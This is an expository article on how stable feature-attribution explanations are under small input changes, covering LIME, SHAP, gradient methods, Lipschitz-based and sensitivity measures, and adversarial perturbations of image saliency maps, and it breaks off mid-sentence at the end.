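# Robustness of Explanation Methods to Small Input Changes: Continuity Criteria and Their Limits for Text and Other Non-Tabular Data

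## Feature attributions and what it means for them to be stable

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs, table rows or pieces of text, into classes. It computes a score for each class, usually a probability, and outputs the highest-scoring class as its label. A large neural network computes these scores using millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read the reasons for a single prediction from those parameters. Explanation methods explain a prediction in terms a person can follow. The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a column, a pixel or a word) a score for its influence on one prediction. A positive score usually means that the feature pushed the model towards the label, and a negative score usually means that it pushed the model away from the label.

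Such scores can reveal that a model makes correct predictions for bad reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The attribution for one post put much of the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

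An explanation method is stable if similar inputs with similar predictions receive similar explanations. If one harmless word in the post were changed and the classifier gave the same answer, but the attribution now pointed to religious vocabulary, a reader would not know which explanation to act on.

### Five ways to compute an attribution

An example is the film review line "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort", which has the label "negative" in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of labelled review sentences. The word "pleasing" suggests a positive review, while "routine" suggests a negative one. A hypothetical classifier gives the full line a 0.80 probability of being negative. Without "pleasing" the probability is 0.90, without "routine" it is 0.20, and without either word it is 0.50. The other five words stay in place and have no effect.

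Occlusion removes one feature and records how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and measured the probability of the correct class. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture was visible. For the imaginary classifier, occlusion gives "routine" a score of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and "pleasing" 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied occlusion to the real sentence with a real network. Their score for "pleasing" was −0.72 because erasing the word cut the network's loss on the correct label (the negative logarithm of that label's probability) by 72%.

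Occlusion tries only one removal per word, and the effect of a word can depend on its company. In the example "routine" adds 0.60 when "pleasing" is present and only 0.40 when it is absent. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, averages over all the orders in which one could add the features. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players:

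φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. With two words there are two orders, so "routine" receives (0.60 + 0.40)/2 = 0.50 and "pleasing" receives (−0.10 − 0.30)/2 = −0.20. These add up to 0.30, the difference between the model's scores for the full line and for the line with neither word. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so for general models, practical versions of SHAP use only a sample of them.

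LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, replaces the model near one input by a simpler model. For text it works as follows.

1. Write the input as a list of ones, one for each distinct word.
2. Draw random altered versions in which some of the ones become zeros, and delete the corresponding words.
3. Run the classifier on each altered version and record its score.
4. Weight each version by its closeness to the original, with the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance (cosine distance for text) and σ sets how quickly the weight fades.
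5. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using at most K words, and read off its coefficients as the attribution.

Suppose the full line has weight 1, each version missing one word has weight 0.5, and the version missing both has weight 0.1. The best-fitting linear model then gives "routine" 0.56 and "pleasing" −0.14. Lundberg and Lee proved that with one choice of weights and no penalty on complexity, this regression's coefficients are the Shapley values.

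| Method | "routine" | "pleasing" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.42 |
| SHAP | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

All of these rows are correct, but each measures something slightly different about the same four scores. With real models the gaps can be much wider. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such disagreement between methods is separate from stability, which compares one method's explanations of two inputs.

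Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. A gradient is the rate at which the model's score changes as one input number changes slightly. A language model represents each word by a token embedding, a vector that often has hundreds of entries, and each entry has its own gradient. The 2021 review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* gives two ways to combine these gradients into one attribution score per word: taking the length of the vector they form, or multiplying each gradient by the matching embedding entry and adding up the products.

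Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, computed gradients for "I hate the movie" in three networks, and in all three the gradients were concentrated on "hate". When they added "though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had large gradients only in the new clause, although it still classified the whole sentence as very negative. Its gradients therefore failed to identify the words that determined the classification.

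One cause of such misses is that a score can level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline b that stands for the absence of the feature (a black image, or an embedding of zeros) and collects the gradient along the straight line from b to x:

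IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, as it should be. The scores from integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(b).

### Continuity and the Lipschitz condition

Write e(x) for the explanation of input x, treated as a list of scores. The explanation is continuous at x if one can keep e(x′) as close as one likes to e(x) by keeping x′ close enough to x. Continuity rules out jumps but sets no limit on speed. The Lipschitz condition does set one. It requires a single finite number L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

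‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector. In words, the explanation may change at most L times as much as the input.

When x moves from 0.99 to 1.01 in the levelling-off function, the output barely changes, from 0.99 to 1.00, but the gradient falls from 1 to 0. The explanation changes by 1 for an input change of 0.02, a ratio of 50. Between 0.999 and 1.001 the ratio is 500, and it grows without limit as the two points approach x = 1 from opposite sides, so no finite L satisfies the condition. Integrated gradients with baseline 0 give 0.99 and 1.00 for the first pair, a ratio of 0.5. Their ratio never exceeds 1, so L = 1 satisfies the condition. Both methods explain the same model, and its output is stable, so a stable output does not guarantee that an explanation of it will be stable too.

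Continuity is a weaker requirement than the Lipschitz condition. For example, an explanation whose score is √x is continuous at zero, but the score moves by 0.01 when x goes from 0 to 0.0001 (a ratio of 100) and by 0.001 when x goes from 0 to 0.000001 (a ratio of 1,000). The ratio grows without limit as the change in x shrinks, so the explanation fails the Lipschitz condition.

Requiring a single L for all inputs is stricter than most people want, because they don't expect a positive review and a negative one to receive the same explanation. Published criteria therefore usually apply to a small region around one input, as the local Lipschitz estimate does. They also require a numerical value for ‖x − x′‖, which can be computed directly from a table of measurements but is much less obvious for phrases such as "mostly routine" and "largely routine".

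### Why anyone should want stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, offer two arguments. The first, about validity, is that an explanation that holds at a point should stay roughly constant around it, whatever form the explanation takes. If "routine" explains the model's prediction for the film line, it should still do so when "intermittently" is changed to "occasionally". An explanation that fails after that change looks more like a fact about one string of characters than about how the model treats similar reviews.

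Their second argument is that people want a simplified model partly to predict what the complex one will do, and it can do this only where it remains valid. The LIME fit above predicts 0.23 for the line without "routine", close to the true 0.20, but 0.37 for the line without either word, where the true score is 0.50. The fit is therefore decent near the original and poor further away. If its coefficients also changed abruptly between nearly identical reviews, there would be no region around the original in which to use them.

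Both arguments depend on the model behaving similarly at nearby points. Where it does not, requiring stability can conflict with faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually relied on. The gradient's jump at x = 1, for example, correctly reflects the slope on either side. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this problem with an image classifier that responds both to the object and to background noise whose relevance varies from picture to picture. They say the explanation should probably include the noisy pixels if the goal is debugging. If the goal is to understand the phenomenon behind the data, they would limit the explanation to the aspects the model uses consistently, which may mean requiring the explanation to be more stable than the model. However, an explanation that leaves out pixels the model used is to that extent less faithful.

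Stability does not imply faithfulness either. A method that returned the same scores for every input would satisfy the Lipschitz condition with L = 0 but reveal nothing about any model. Real methods can come close to this. Sarpong and Commey recount an experiment in which guided backpropagation, a gradient method for images, produced much the same maps after the experimenters replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds the explanation. The header words in the newsgroup example were implausible as reasons, but pointing to them was useful because the classifier depended on them.

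### What a stability criterion has to fix

Explanations can also differ when the input stays the same. LIME and some versions of SHAP draw random samples, so two runs on one input can return different scores. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) addresses this problem by estimating how much the score distributions of different features overlap. Explanations can also differ between models retrained with only the random seed changed. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) studied this by training 200 copies of a language model and comparing explanations of texts on which equally accurate copies agreed. Stability here refers to how explanations respond to changes in the input while the trained model stays fixed.

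*Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of ways to evaluate explanations, finds that continuity criteria differ mainly in which inputs they count as similar. Defining such a criterion requires five choices.

1. The neighbourhood is the set of altered inputs that count as close to the original. It may be every point within a fixed radius, the nearest real examples in a dataset, or every version of a sentence with one word swapped for a synonym.

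2. The input distance measures how far an altered input lies from the original. Some criteria divide by it, so that a large change in the input excuses a large change in the explanation. Others use it only to draw the edge of the neighbourhood.

3. The explanation distance measures how far two explanations differ. Take scores of (0.60, −0.10) for "routine" and "pleasing", and then halve both. The ordinary straight-line distance between the two explanations is about 0.30. A measure that compares only the ranking of the words gives zero.

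4. The prediction condition requires the model's label, or its score, to stay the same or nearly so. Without it, a criterion would penalise an explanation for changing when the verdict had changed too. The online catalogue of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists criteria that demand the same prediction and others that demand similar raw scores. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, a 2026 paper on explaining a model's uncertainty, adapts the condition to a continuous quantity: it generates 50 altered inputs and keeps those on which the uncertainty estimate moves by less than 0.05.

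5. The last choice is between worst-case and average stability. If nine altered reviews each shift the explanation by 0.01 and a tenth shifts it by 0.90, the average is about 0.10 and the worst case is 0.90. An adversary would look for the tenth review. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, are interested in ordinary operating noise and take the average, Δ, which they convert into a reliability score of 1/(1 + Δ). On these ten reviews that score would be about 0.91, which looks reassuring unless the tenth review is the one that matters.

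## The local Lipschitz estimate for tables and images

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued for stability and proposed a way to measure it, the local Lipschitz estimate, which later papers still use and modify. They see no reason to expect uniform explanations for inputs far apart, so they replace the single L of the Lipschitz condition with a separate L for each input x, which only has to hold within some radius of x.

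Nobody knows this L in advance for a method such as LIME, so one has to estimate it:

L̂(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within distance ε of x

The neighbourhood is a ball of radius ε, both distances are Euclidean, and the maximum makes this a worst-case criterion. The formula does not limit how much the prediction may change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola have in mind input changes too subtle to alter the prediction much, but they rely on the small radius to ensure this.

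### An example with two features

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications on income x₁ and debt x₂, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and approves any application that scores above 0.5:

F(x) = 0.3 + 0.6·x₁ − 0.4·max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

Debt counts against an applicant only when it exceeds 0.5. The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, is a standard component of neural networks. A gradient explanation equals (0.6, 0) for debts below 0.5 and (0.6, −0.4) for debts above it.

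An applicant with income 0.60 and debt 0.48 scores 0.66. Here are four altered versions of the application within a radius of 0.1:

| Altered input | Score | Input distance | Explanation distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.65, 0.48) | 0.690 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.60, 0.58) | 0.628 | 0.100 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| (0.60, 0.51) | 0.656 | 0.030 | 0.4 | 13.3 |
| (0.60, 0.501) | 0.660 | 0.021 | 0.4 | 19.0 |

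As the altered debt approaches 0.5 from above, the ratio approaches 20, so the local Lipschitz estimate is 20. For an applicant with a debt of 0.499, the same calculation gives 400. The explanation changes by 0.4 in both cases, so the second estimate is higher only because that applicant is closer to the point where the model's slope changes.

### Searching for the worst neighbour

With a real model there is no formula to inspect, so one can only choose an altered input, run the explanation method on it and compute the ratio. Most explanation methods are not differentiable from end to end, so gradient ascent cannot be used on them to find the maximum, and every evaluation requires a complete explanation. Random sampling is also inefficient. If each feature of the first applicant may move by up to 0.1, only about one random point in 1,400 gives a ratio of 18 or more.

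Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the ratios measured so far, uses the model to pick a point that is either likely to have a high ratio or in a region with few measurements, measures the ratio there, and refits the model. They set ε to 0.1 and allowed 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. They also replaced the ball with a box, in which each feature may move by at most ε, because a box is easier to search.

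A search can miss the worst neighbour, so its result is a lower bound on the true maximum. The smaller budget for LIME and SHAP would therefore tend to make them look more stable than they are. Variation between runs on the same input can make them look less stable. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.05, an altered input at a distance of 0.001 can produce a ratio of about 50, even if the model is linear. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report no correction for this, so their figures for LIME and SHAP mix sensitivity to the input with sampling noise.

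### The 2018 experiments

The first experiment used a synthetic dataset with two features. For a linear classifier, LIME and SHAP gave nearby points similar explanations. For a two-layer neural network, both methods' explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points, and LIME's explanations often differed from SHAP's.

The next test used tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. For each table, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and computed the estimate for LIME and SHAP on a random sample of test points. (The text gives 200 points per dataset, but the caption of the results figure gives 100.) In the Boston dataset, the search found an input extremely close to the original with considerably different attributions. Random forests are a hard case for any explanation method because their scores change in steps, so a tiny change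 in one column can cause a jump. Without a prediction condition, the estimate cannot distinguish a jump in the model's score from a jump in the explanation.

The digit experiment is more informative on this point. Adding random noise to a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection barely changed the network's probability for the predicted class, but it changed the explanations considerably, and those from LIME and occlusion dramatically in some cases. In a search for the worst neighbours of 100 digits, all seven methods were significantly affected, LIME most of all. LIME scores whole patches of an image and leaves many of them at zero, so a small change in the input can move an entire patch's score to or from zero.

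Searching on 224 by 224 pixel photographs took too much computation to do more than a few times. In the published example, a ResNet (a deep image classifier) labelled a dog as a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. The search then altered the picture in ways mostly invisible to the eye. The probability barely changed, to 0.7307, but the saliency map, which shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, looked remarkably different. One picture shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. Later work that deliberately searches for damaging image changes examines how often they occur.

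Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that LIME, SHAP and other methods that alter the input are less stable than gradient methods. The digit results support this for LIME, but the comparison depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in an explanation doubles L̂ without changing which features look important. They acknowledge that no value of L̂ is ideal for every application and use it only to compare methods, but those methods do not all produce scores of the same size.

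### Comparing only real examples

Small continuous changes make little sense for a column such as "type of offence". Even in numerical tables, they can produce combinations of values that never occur in real data. For such cases, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define a weaker, finite-sample estimate that uses the same ratio but takes the maximum only over test examples within ε of x. This needs no search because the number of pairs is finite.

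They applied it to COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with categorical columns, using logistic regression as the classifier and about 600 test examples. They show the pair with the largest ratio, again at ε = 0.1, along with its two explanations. Logistic regression is smooth, so sudden steps in its output cannot cause a large ratio here.

The finite-sample estimate avoids unrealistic inputs, but it depends on the available data. An unusual defendant may have no neighbour within ε, so the estimate cannot be computed for them. The estimate also depends on how the columns are coded. If a yes/no column takes the values 0 and 1, two defendants who differ in that column are at least 1 apart, and a radius of 0.1 excludes the pair.

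### Maximum sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the denominator. Their maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius r:

SENS_MAX(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all x′ within distance r of x

In the loan example, maximum sensitivity is 0.4 for both the applicant with debt 0.48 and the one with debt 0.499. It is much easier to estimate than L̂. Around the first applicant, 40% of the points in the box have debts above 0.5, so ten random draws find the maximum with over 99% probability. Maximum sensitivity also stays finite whenever the explanation scores are bounded, whereas Yeh and colleagues note that the local Lipschitz ratio can be unbounded for gradients of ReLU networks. Maximum sensitivity never exceeds r times the largest local ratio.

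Without the denominator, however, the criterion no longer tests continuity. An explanation that jumps by 0.4 after an imperceptible change has the same maximum sensitivity as one that changes gradually by 0.4 across the whole radius. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also points out that bounding maximum sensitivity does not require continuity, while bounding the local ratio forces the explanation of x′ to approach that of x as x′ approaches x.

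Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean over random draws, which gives 0.16 for the first applicant. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, uses both the maximum and the average, and estimates them by adding uniform random noise to each type of input. The names are not used consistently, so numbers published under the same name may not be comparable. For example, *FRInGe* (2026) reports a "Max Sensitivity" that rescales each explanation to length 1 and divides the change in the explanation by the size of the noise, which makes it a local Lipschitz estimate from ten random draws.

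### Should the explanation move when the model does?

All of these measures count any change in the explanation as instability, but a faithful explanation sometimes has to change. In the loan example, the gradient should jump at 0.5 because that is where debt starts to matter.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's answer, as with their noisy pictures, depends on whether the explanation is meant for debugging or understanding. A bank's auditor checking the model for errors would want to see the jump at 0.5. An applicant with a debt of 0.48 would be badly served by an explanation that gives debt a score of zero when a slightly larger loan would make it count. This is reasonable, but it means that a high L̂ is not always a defect, and L̂ alone is not enough to tell when it is.

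Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, try to include the model's behaviour in the measure. They trained a small network on points arranged in circles and altered some of the inputs. Every altered input kept its label, but some had internal representations (the values computed in the network's hidden layer) that resembled those of the other class. The network was reaching the same answer through a different computation, and they argue that the explanation should reflect this.

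Their three measures share a numerator, the percentage change in the explanation, and require the label to stay the same. Each takes the maximum over altered inputs of one of these ratios:

- Relative input stability: ‖(e(x) − e(x′))/e(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′)/x‖
- Relative representation stability: ‖(e(x) − e(x′))/e(x)‖ / ‖(h(x) − h(x′))/h(x)‖
- Relative output stability: ‖(e(x) − e(x′))/e(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

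Here h(x) is the internal representation and z(x) is the vector of logits, the raw class scores before conversion into probabilities. The divisions inside the double bars are entry by entry, and a small minimum value keeps the denominator away from zero. Higher values mean less stability, despite the names. Using percentages also deals with the problem of scale, since doubling every score no longer changes the result.

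Suppose an applicant has income 0.60 and debt 0.52, and the debt falls to 0.49. The gradient changes from (0.6, −0.4) to (0.6, 0), so debt's attribution score changes by 100% and the numerator is 1. We treat the hidden layer as (x₁, x₂ − 0.5), before the ReLU, and the score F as the logit.

| Measure | Change in the denominator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | debt falls by 5.8% | 17 |
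| Relative representation stability | second hidden value falls by 150%, from 0.02 to −0.01 | 0.67 |
| Relative output stability | score rises by 0.008 | 125 |

The ratios are on different scales, so 125 and 17 cannot be compared directly. But the denominators show how far each measure answers the objection. The hidden value crosses zero, which makes the gradient jump, so relative representation stability allows for the jump. The output barely moves, so relative output stability counts a correct change in the gradient as severe instability. Relative output stability helps only when a change in the model's behaviour also changes its score.

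Relative representation stability requires access to the model's internals and a choice of layer. A large change in hidden values that don't affect the prediction would also make an erratic explanation look stable. All three measures fail when an original score is zero. For example, the applicant with debt 0.48 has the explanation (0.6, 0), and the percentage change from 0 to −0.4 is undefined. LIME routinely produces such zeros.

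Agarwal and colleagues also derive a bound on relative input stability. For a layer with Lipschitz constant L₁, it should be at most L₁ · ‖h(x)‖/‖x‖ times relative representation stability. The loan example contradicts the bound as printed. There, L₁ is 1 and the fraction is about 0.76, so the bound is 0.5, but the ratio is 17. The derivation works if one inverts the fraction and divides each difference by the length of the whole vector instead of entry by entry. Agarwal and colleagues report that their measurements never violated the bound, which was on average 233% above the measured values.

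Those measurements came from three tables: German credit records, COMPAS and the Adult income data. The experiments used 100 test points from each table, with 50 altered versions of every point, and compared seven sets of attributions, one of them a random control. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average. The models were logistic regressions and networks with a single hidden layer of 100 units, so the result may not hold for large networks.

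Another response to the objection is to make the prediction condition stricter. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) show that the assumption of unchanged behaviour can fail. Their classifier mislabelled about half of the altered images under uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% under noise of up to 0.06. They count an input as similar only if the logit of the predicted class also stays within a margin δ. To find such inputs, they train a separate image generator for each picture and average the explanation distance over the images it produces.

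Kiourti and colleagues compared networks trained well and badly on the same data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an existing sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for a network with 83.9% accuracy but fourth for one with 56.9%. Their own measure gave the same ranking for both. They take this as evidence that their measure isolates the explanation method from the model, but a method could actually be more stable on one network than on another, and a measure that failed to show this would be worse. Their margin is also generous. Their example images use δ = 5, and a shift of 5 multiplies the odds of the predicted class by about 148 if the other logits stay fixed.

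Some instability seems to depend on the data. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, computed the local Lipschitz estimate for SHAP from 30 samples per input. SHAP was more stable where the classes were well separated than where they overlapped. They suggest showing feature attributions only in the well-separated regions, and showing a similar example that received a different label where classes overlap.

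### A constant explanation gets a perfect score

A method that returned (0.5, 0.5) for every loan application would satisfy the Lipschitz condition with L = 0 and score 0 on maximum sensitivity and all three relative measures. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation has the lowest sensitivity but may be nonsense.

They pair sensitivity with a second measure, infidelity. Let I be a large change to the input, such as the removal of a feature. An explanation predicts that the score will fall by I · e(x), the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its score. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

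INFD = E[(I · e(x) − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²]

Setting the first applicant's income to zero lowers the score by 0.36. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36, so its error is zero. The constant explanation predicts a fall of 0.30, and an explanation that assigned zero to every feature would predict no fall.

Making an explanation more stable can also make it more faithful. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, smoothing lowers both sensitivity and infidelity. On MNIST, SmoothGrad cut the plain gradient's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where the gradient's sensitivity stayed at 1.15 and its infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94.

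Later results are less favourable. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in the tests by Kiourti and colleagues but had the lowest fidelity, which they measured as a correlation instead of a squared error. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found that SmoothGrad did not substantially improve either faithfulness or stability. To make sense of the theory, Sarpong and Commey suggest that the real conflict is between fidelity to the model at one point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood. Smoothing gives up some of the first to gain some of the second, so whether it appears to improve faithfulness depends on which of them the measure tests.

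A stability measure should detect random explanations more easily than constant ones. In *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) replaced both the predictions and the explanations with random noise and computed maximum and average sensitivity. They expected a value of 1 but obtained 0.011 and 0.010, close to a perfect score, and concluded that the measures are unreliable. But the measures as defined cannot give such low values if new noise is drawn for every altered input, because two independent draws from their noise distribution differ by about 1.13 on average for a single pixel, and by more for a whole image. The experiment must have involved some rescaling or reused the same noise, so the result is better evidence against one implementation than against the measures.

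Their other test is questionable for a different reason. They explained a decision tree's predictions by the features on the path it had followed, and assumed that a correct measure must find these explanations perfectly stable, as both measures did. But when an input crosses one of the tree's thresholds, the tree follows a different path, and a faithful explanation should then change.

### What larger benchmarks report

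The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Klein and colleagues compared 17 explanation methods on images, using several datasets and network types. These are the stability ranks of six of them, where 1 is the most stable:

| Method | Local Lipschitz | Maximum sensitivity | Relative input | Relative output | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
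| Gradient × input | 5 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Plain gradient | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected gradients | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Expected gradients is a variant of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines, and Kernel SHAP is a sampling-based version of SHAP. A likely reason for the reversal is that the relative measures use percentage changes. Integrated gradients and gradient × input multiply gradients by the pixel's value (or its distance from a black baseline), so dark pixels get scores near zero, and a small absolute change in such a score is a large percentage change.

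LIME and Kernel SHAP come last on every measure in the table. This is consistent with the 2018 finding, but much of the apparent instability is probably variation between reruns, because Klein and colleagues gave both methods only ten samples per explanation. They divided images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for a 224-pixel image, and ten samples are too few to determine 196 scores. Each local Lipschitz estimate for images also came from only five altered inputs, compared with searches of up to 200 evaluations in the original experiments.

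In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation (occlusion for table columns) on 32 datasets. LIME was generally the most stable. Its average sensitivity was 0.18, against 1.36 for Kernel SHAP, for models with an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 90–95% and on examples that every model classified correctly. But LIME was also less faithful, scoring 0.13 against 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its settings may explain both results. Pereira and colleagues used a very narrow neighbourhood and a regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero. Scores that are always close to zero have little room to change, which would be a mild case of the constant-explanation problem.

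They also found rare, extreme failures even where average sensitivity was moderate. For feature ablation, in one group of misclassified examples, average sensitivity had a mean of 0.27, while maximum sensitivity had a mean of 12.8 and reached 72.6. However, these figures cannot come from the same draws on the same scale. With 20 altered inputs per example, the average must be at least a twentieth of the maximum, so its mean here would be at least 0.64.

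## Image perturbations that change a saliency map, and bounds on the change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treated the explanation method as a black box, so they could search only a few full-size photographs for nearby inputs whose explanations were very different. With access to the network, following gradients makes this search much faster. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used gradients to search hundreds of photographs in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. The paper appeared at a conference in 2019, and its results are for image classifiers of that period.

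The network's weights stay fixed. For each image x, the search looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximise D(e(x), e(x + δ)), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and x + δ keeps the label of x

In the main examples ε is 8, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so each colour value can change by up to about 3% of its range. The prediction condition requires only that the label stay the same, but Ghorbani and colleagues report that the network's confidence did not change significantly either. They divide each map's absolute scores by their sum, which avoids the scale problem of the local Lipschitz estimate.

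D depends on the attacker's goal. One attack lowers the scores of the pixels that were originally most important, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third raises the scores in a chosen region. Each attack takes 300 small steps to increase D and keeps the image with the largest D that the network still gives the original label. These steps use the derivative of a gradient, and in a ReLU network that derivative is zero almost everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, during the search, and then test the finished image on the original network.

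They attacked plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference image back through the network. The classifier was SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, and the test set was 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They compared maps by the rank correlation of all pixels, the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, and the shift in the centre of mass.

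When random noise raised or lowered each pixel's value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average with each of the three methods. The deliberate attacks changed the saliency maps far more. Integrated gradients were the hardest to change on all three measures, though still vulnerable. In a photograph of a trailer truck, a targeted attack moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck for every method.

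The figure for random noise makes the change in the map look larger than it is. A thousand pixels are about 2% of a 224 by 224 photograph, and two maps can highlight the same dog while sharing few exact pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise changed local patches of the map but left its overall shape mostly intact. They found that the shift in the centre of mass corresponded best to visible change, and that the attack designed to maximise that shift also produced the most visible changes.

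The small pictures in CIFAR-10 were harder to attack, which Ghorbani and colleagues attribute to their having fewer pixels. For a one-layer model g(w · x), a small input change δ alters every entry of the gradient by the same fraction, (w · δ) · g″/g′. If an attacker moves each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When w has length 1 and consists of d weights of equal size, that sum is √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

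In this calculation, every entry changes by the same fraction, so dividing by the sum of the scores removes the change and leaves the one-layer model's map unchanged. The calculation therefore doesn't explain changes in a map's shape, which require the gradient to change direction.

### Why the gradient turns

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the entire new map. Given a target map t, they search for an image x′ that minimises

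‖e(x′) − t‖² + γ · ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖²

Here F is the vector of all the class outputs, and γ sets how strongly the search limits changes to them. Limiting changes to all the outputs is a stricter condition than keeping the label. The tests covered six explanation methods on VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, with 100 images per method. A photograph of a dog could be altered to produce the map of a cat. Every image kept its label, and the output vector typically changed by about 0.001. Three other convolutional networks gave comparable results.

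They explain this geometrically. Inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Moving along the contour leaves the output unchanged but turns the gradient as the contour bends. A step of 0.01 along a circular contour turns the gradient by about half a degree if the circle's radius is 1, and by 57 degrees if it is 0.01.

The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius. For general surfaces, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

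‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

where n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, λ_max is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the surface. The left inequality holds because the gradient can turn no faster than the maximum curvature at any point on the path. The right one applies to networks that use softplus, log(1 + exp(βt))/β, where a smaller β means more rounding. The constant C depends on the weights. The proof also requires the gradient's length to stay above some positive value.

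The contours of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. The loan model has such a kink at a debt of 0.5, where the gradient turns by 34 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues suggest computing the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus, while the original network still makes the predictions. In the loan model this has the following effect on debt's gradient:

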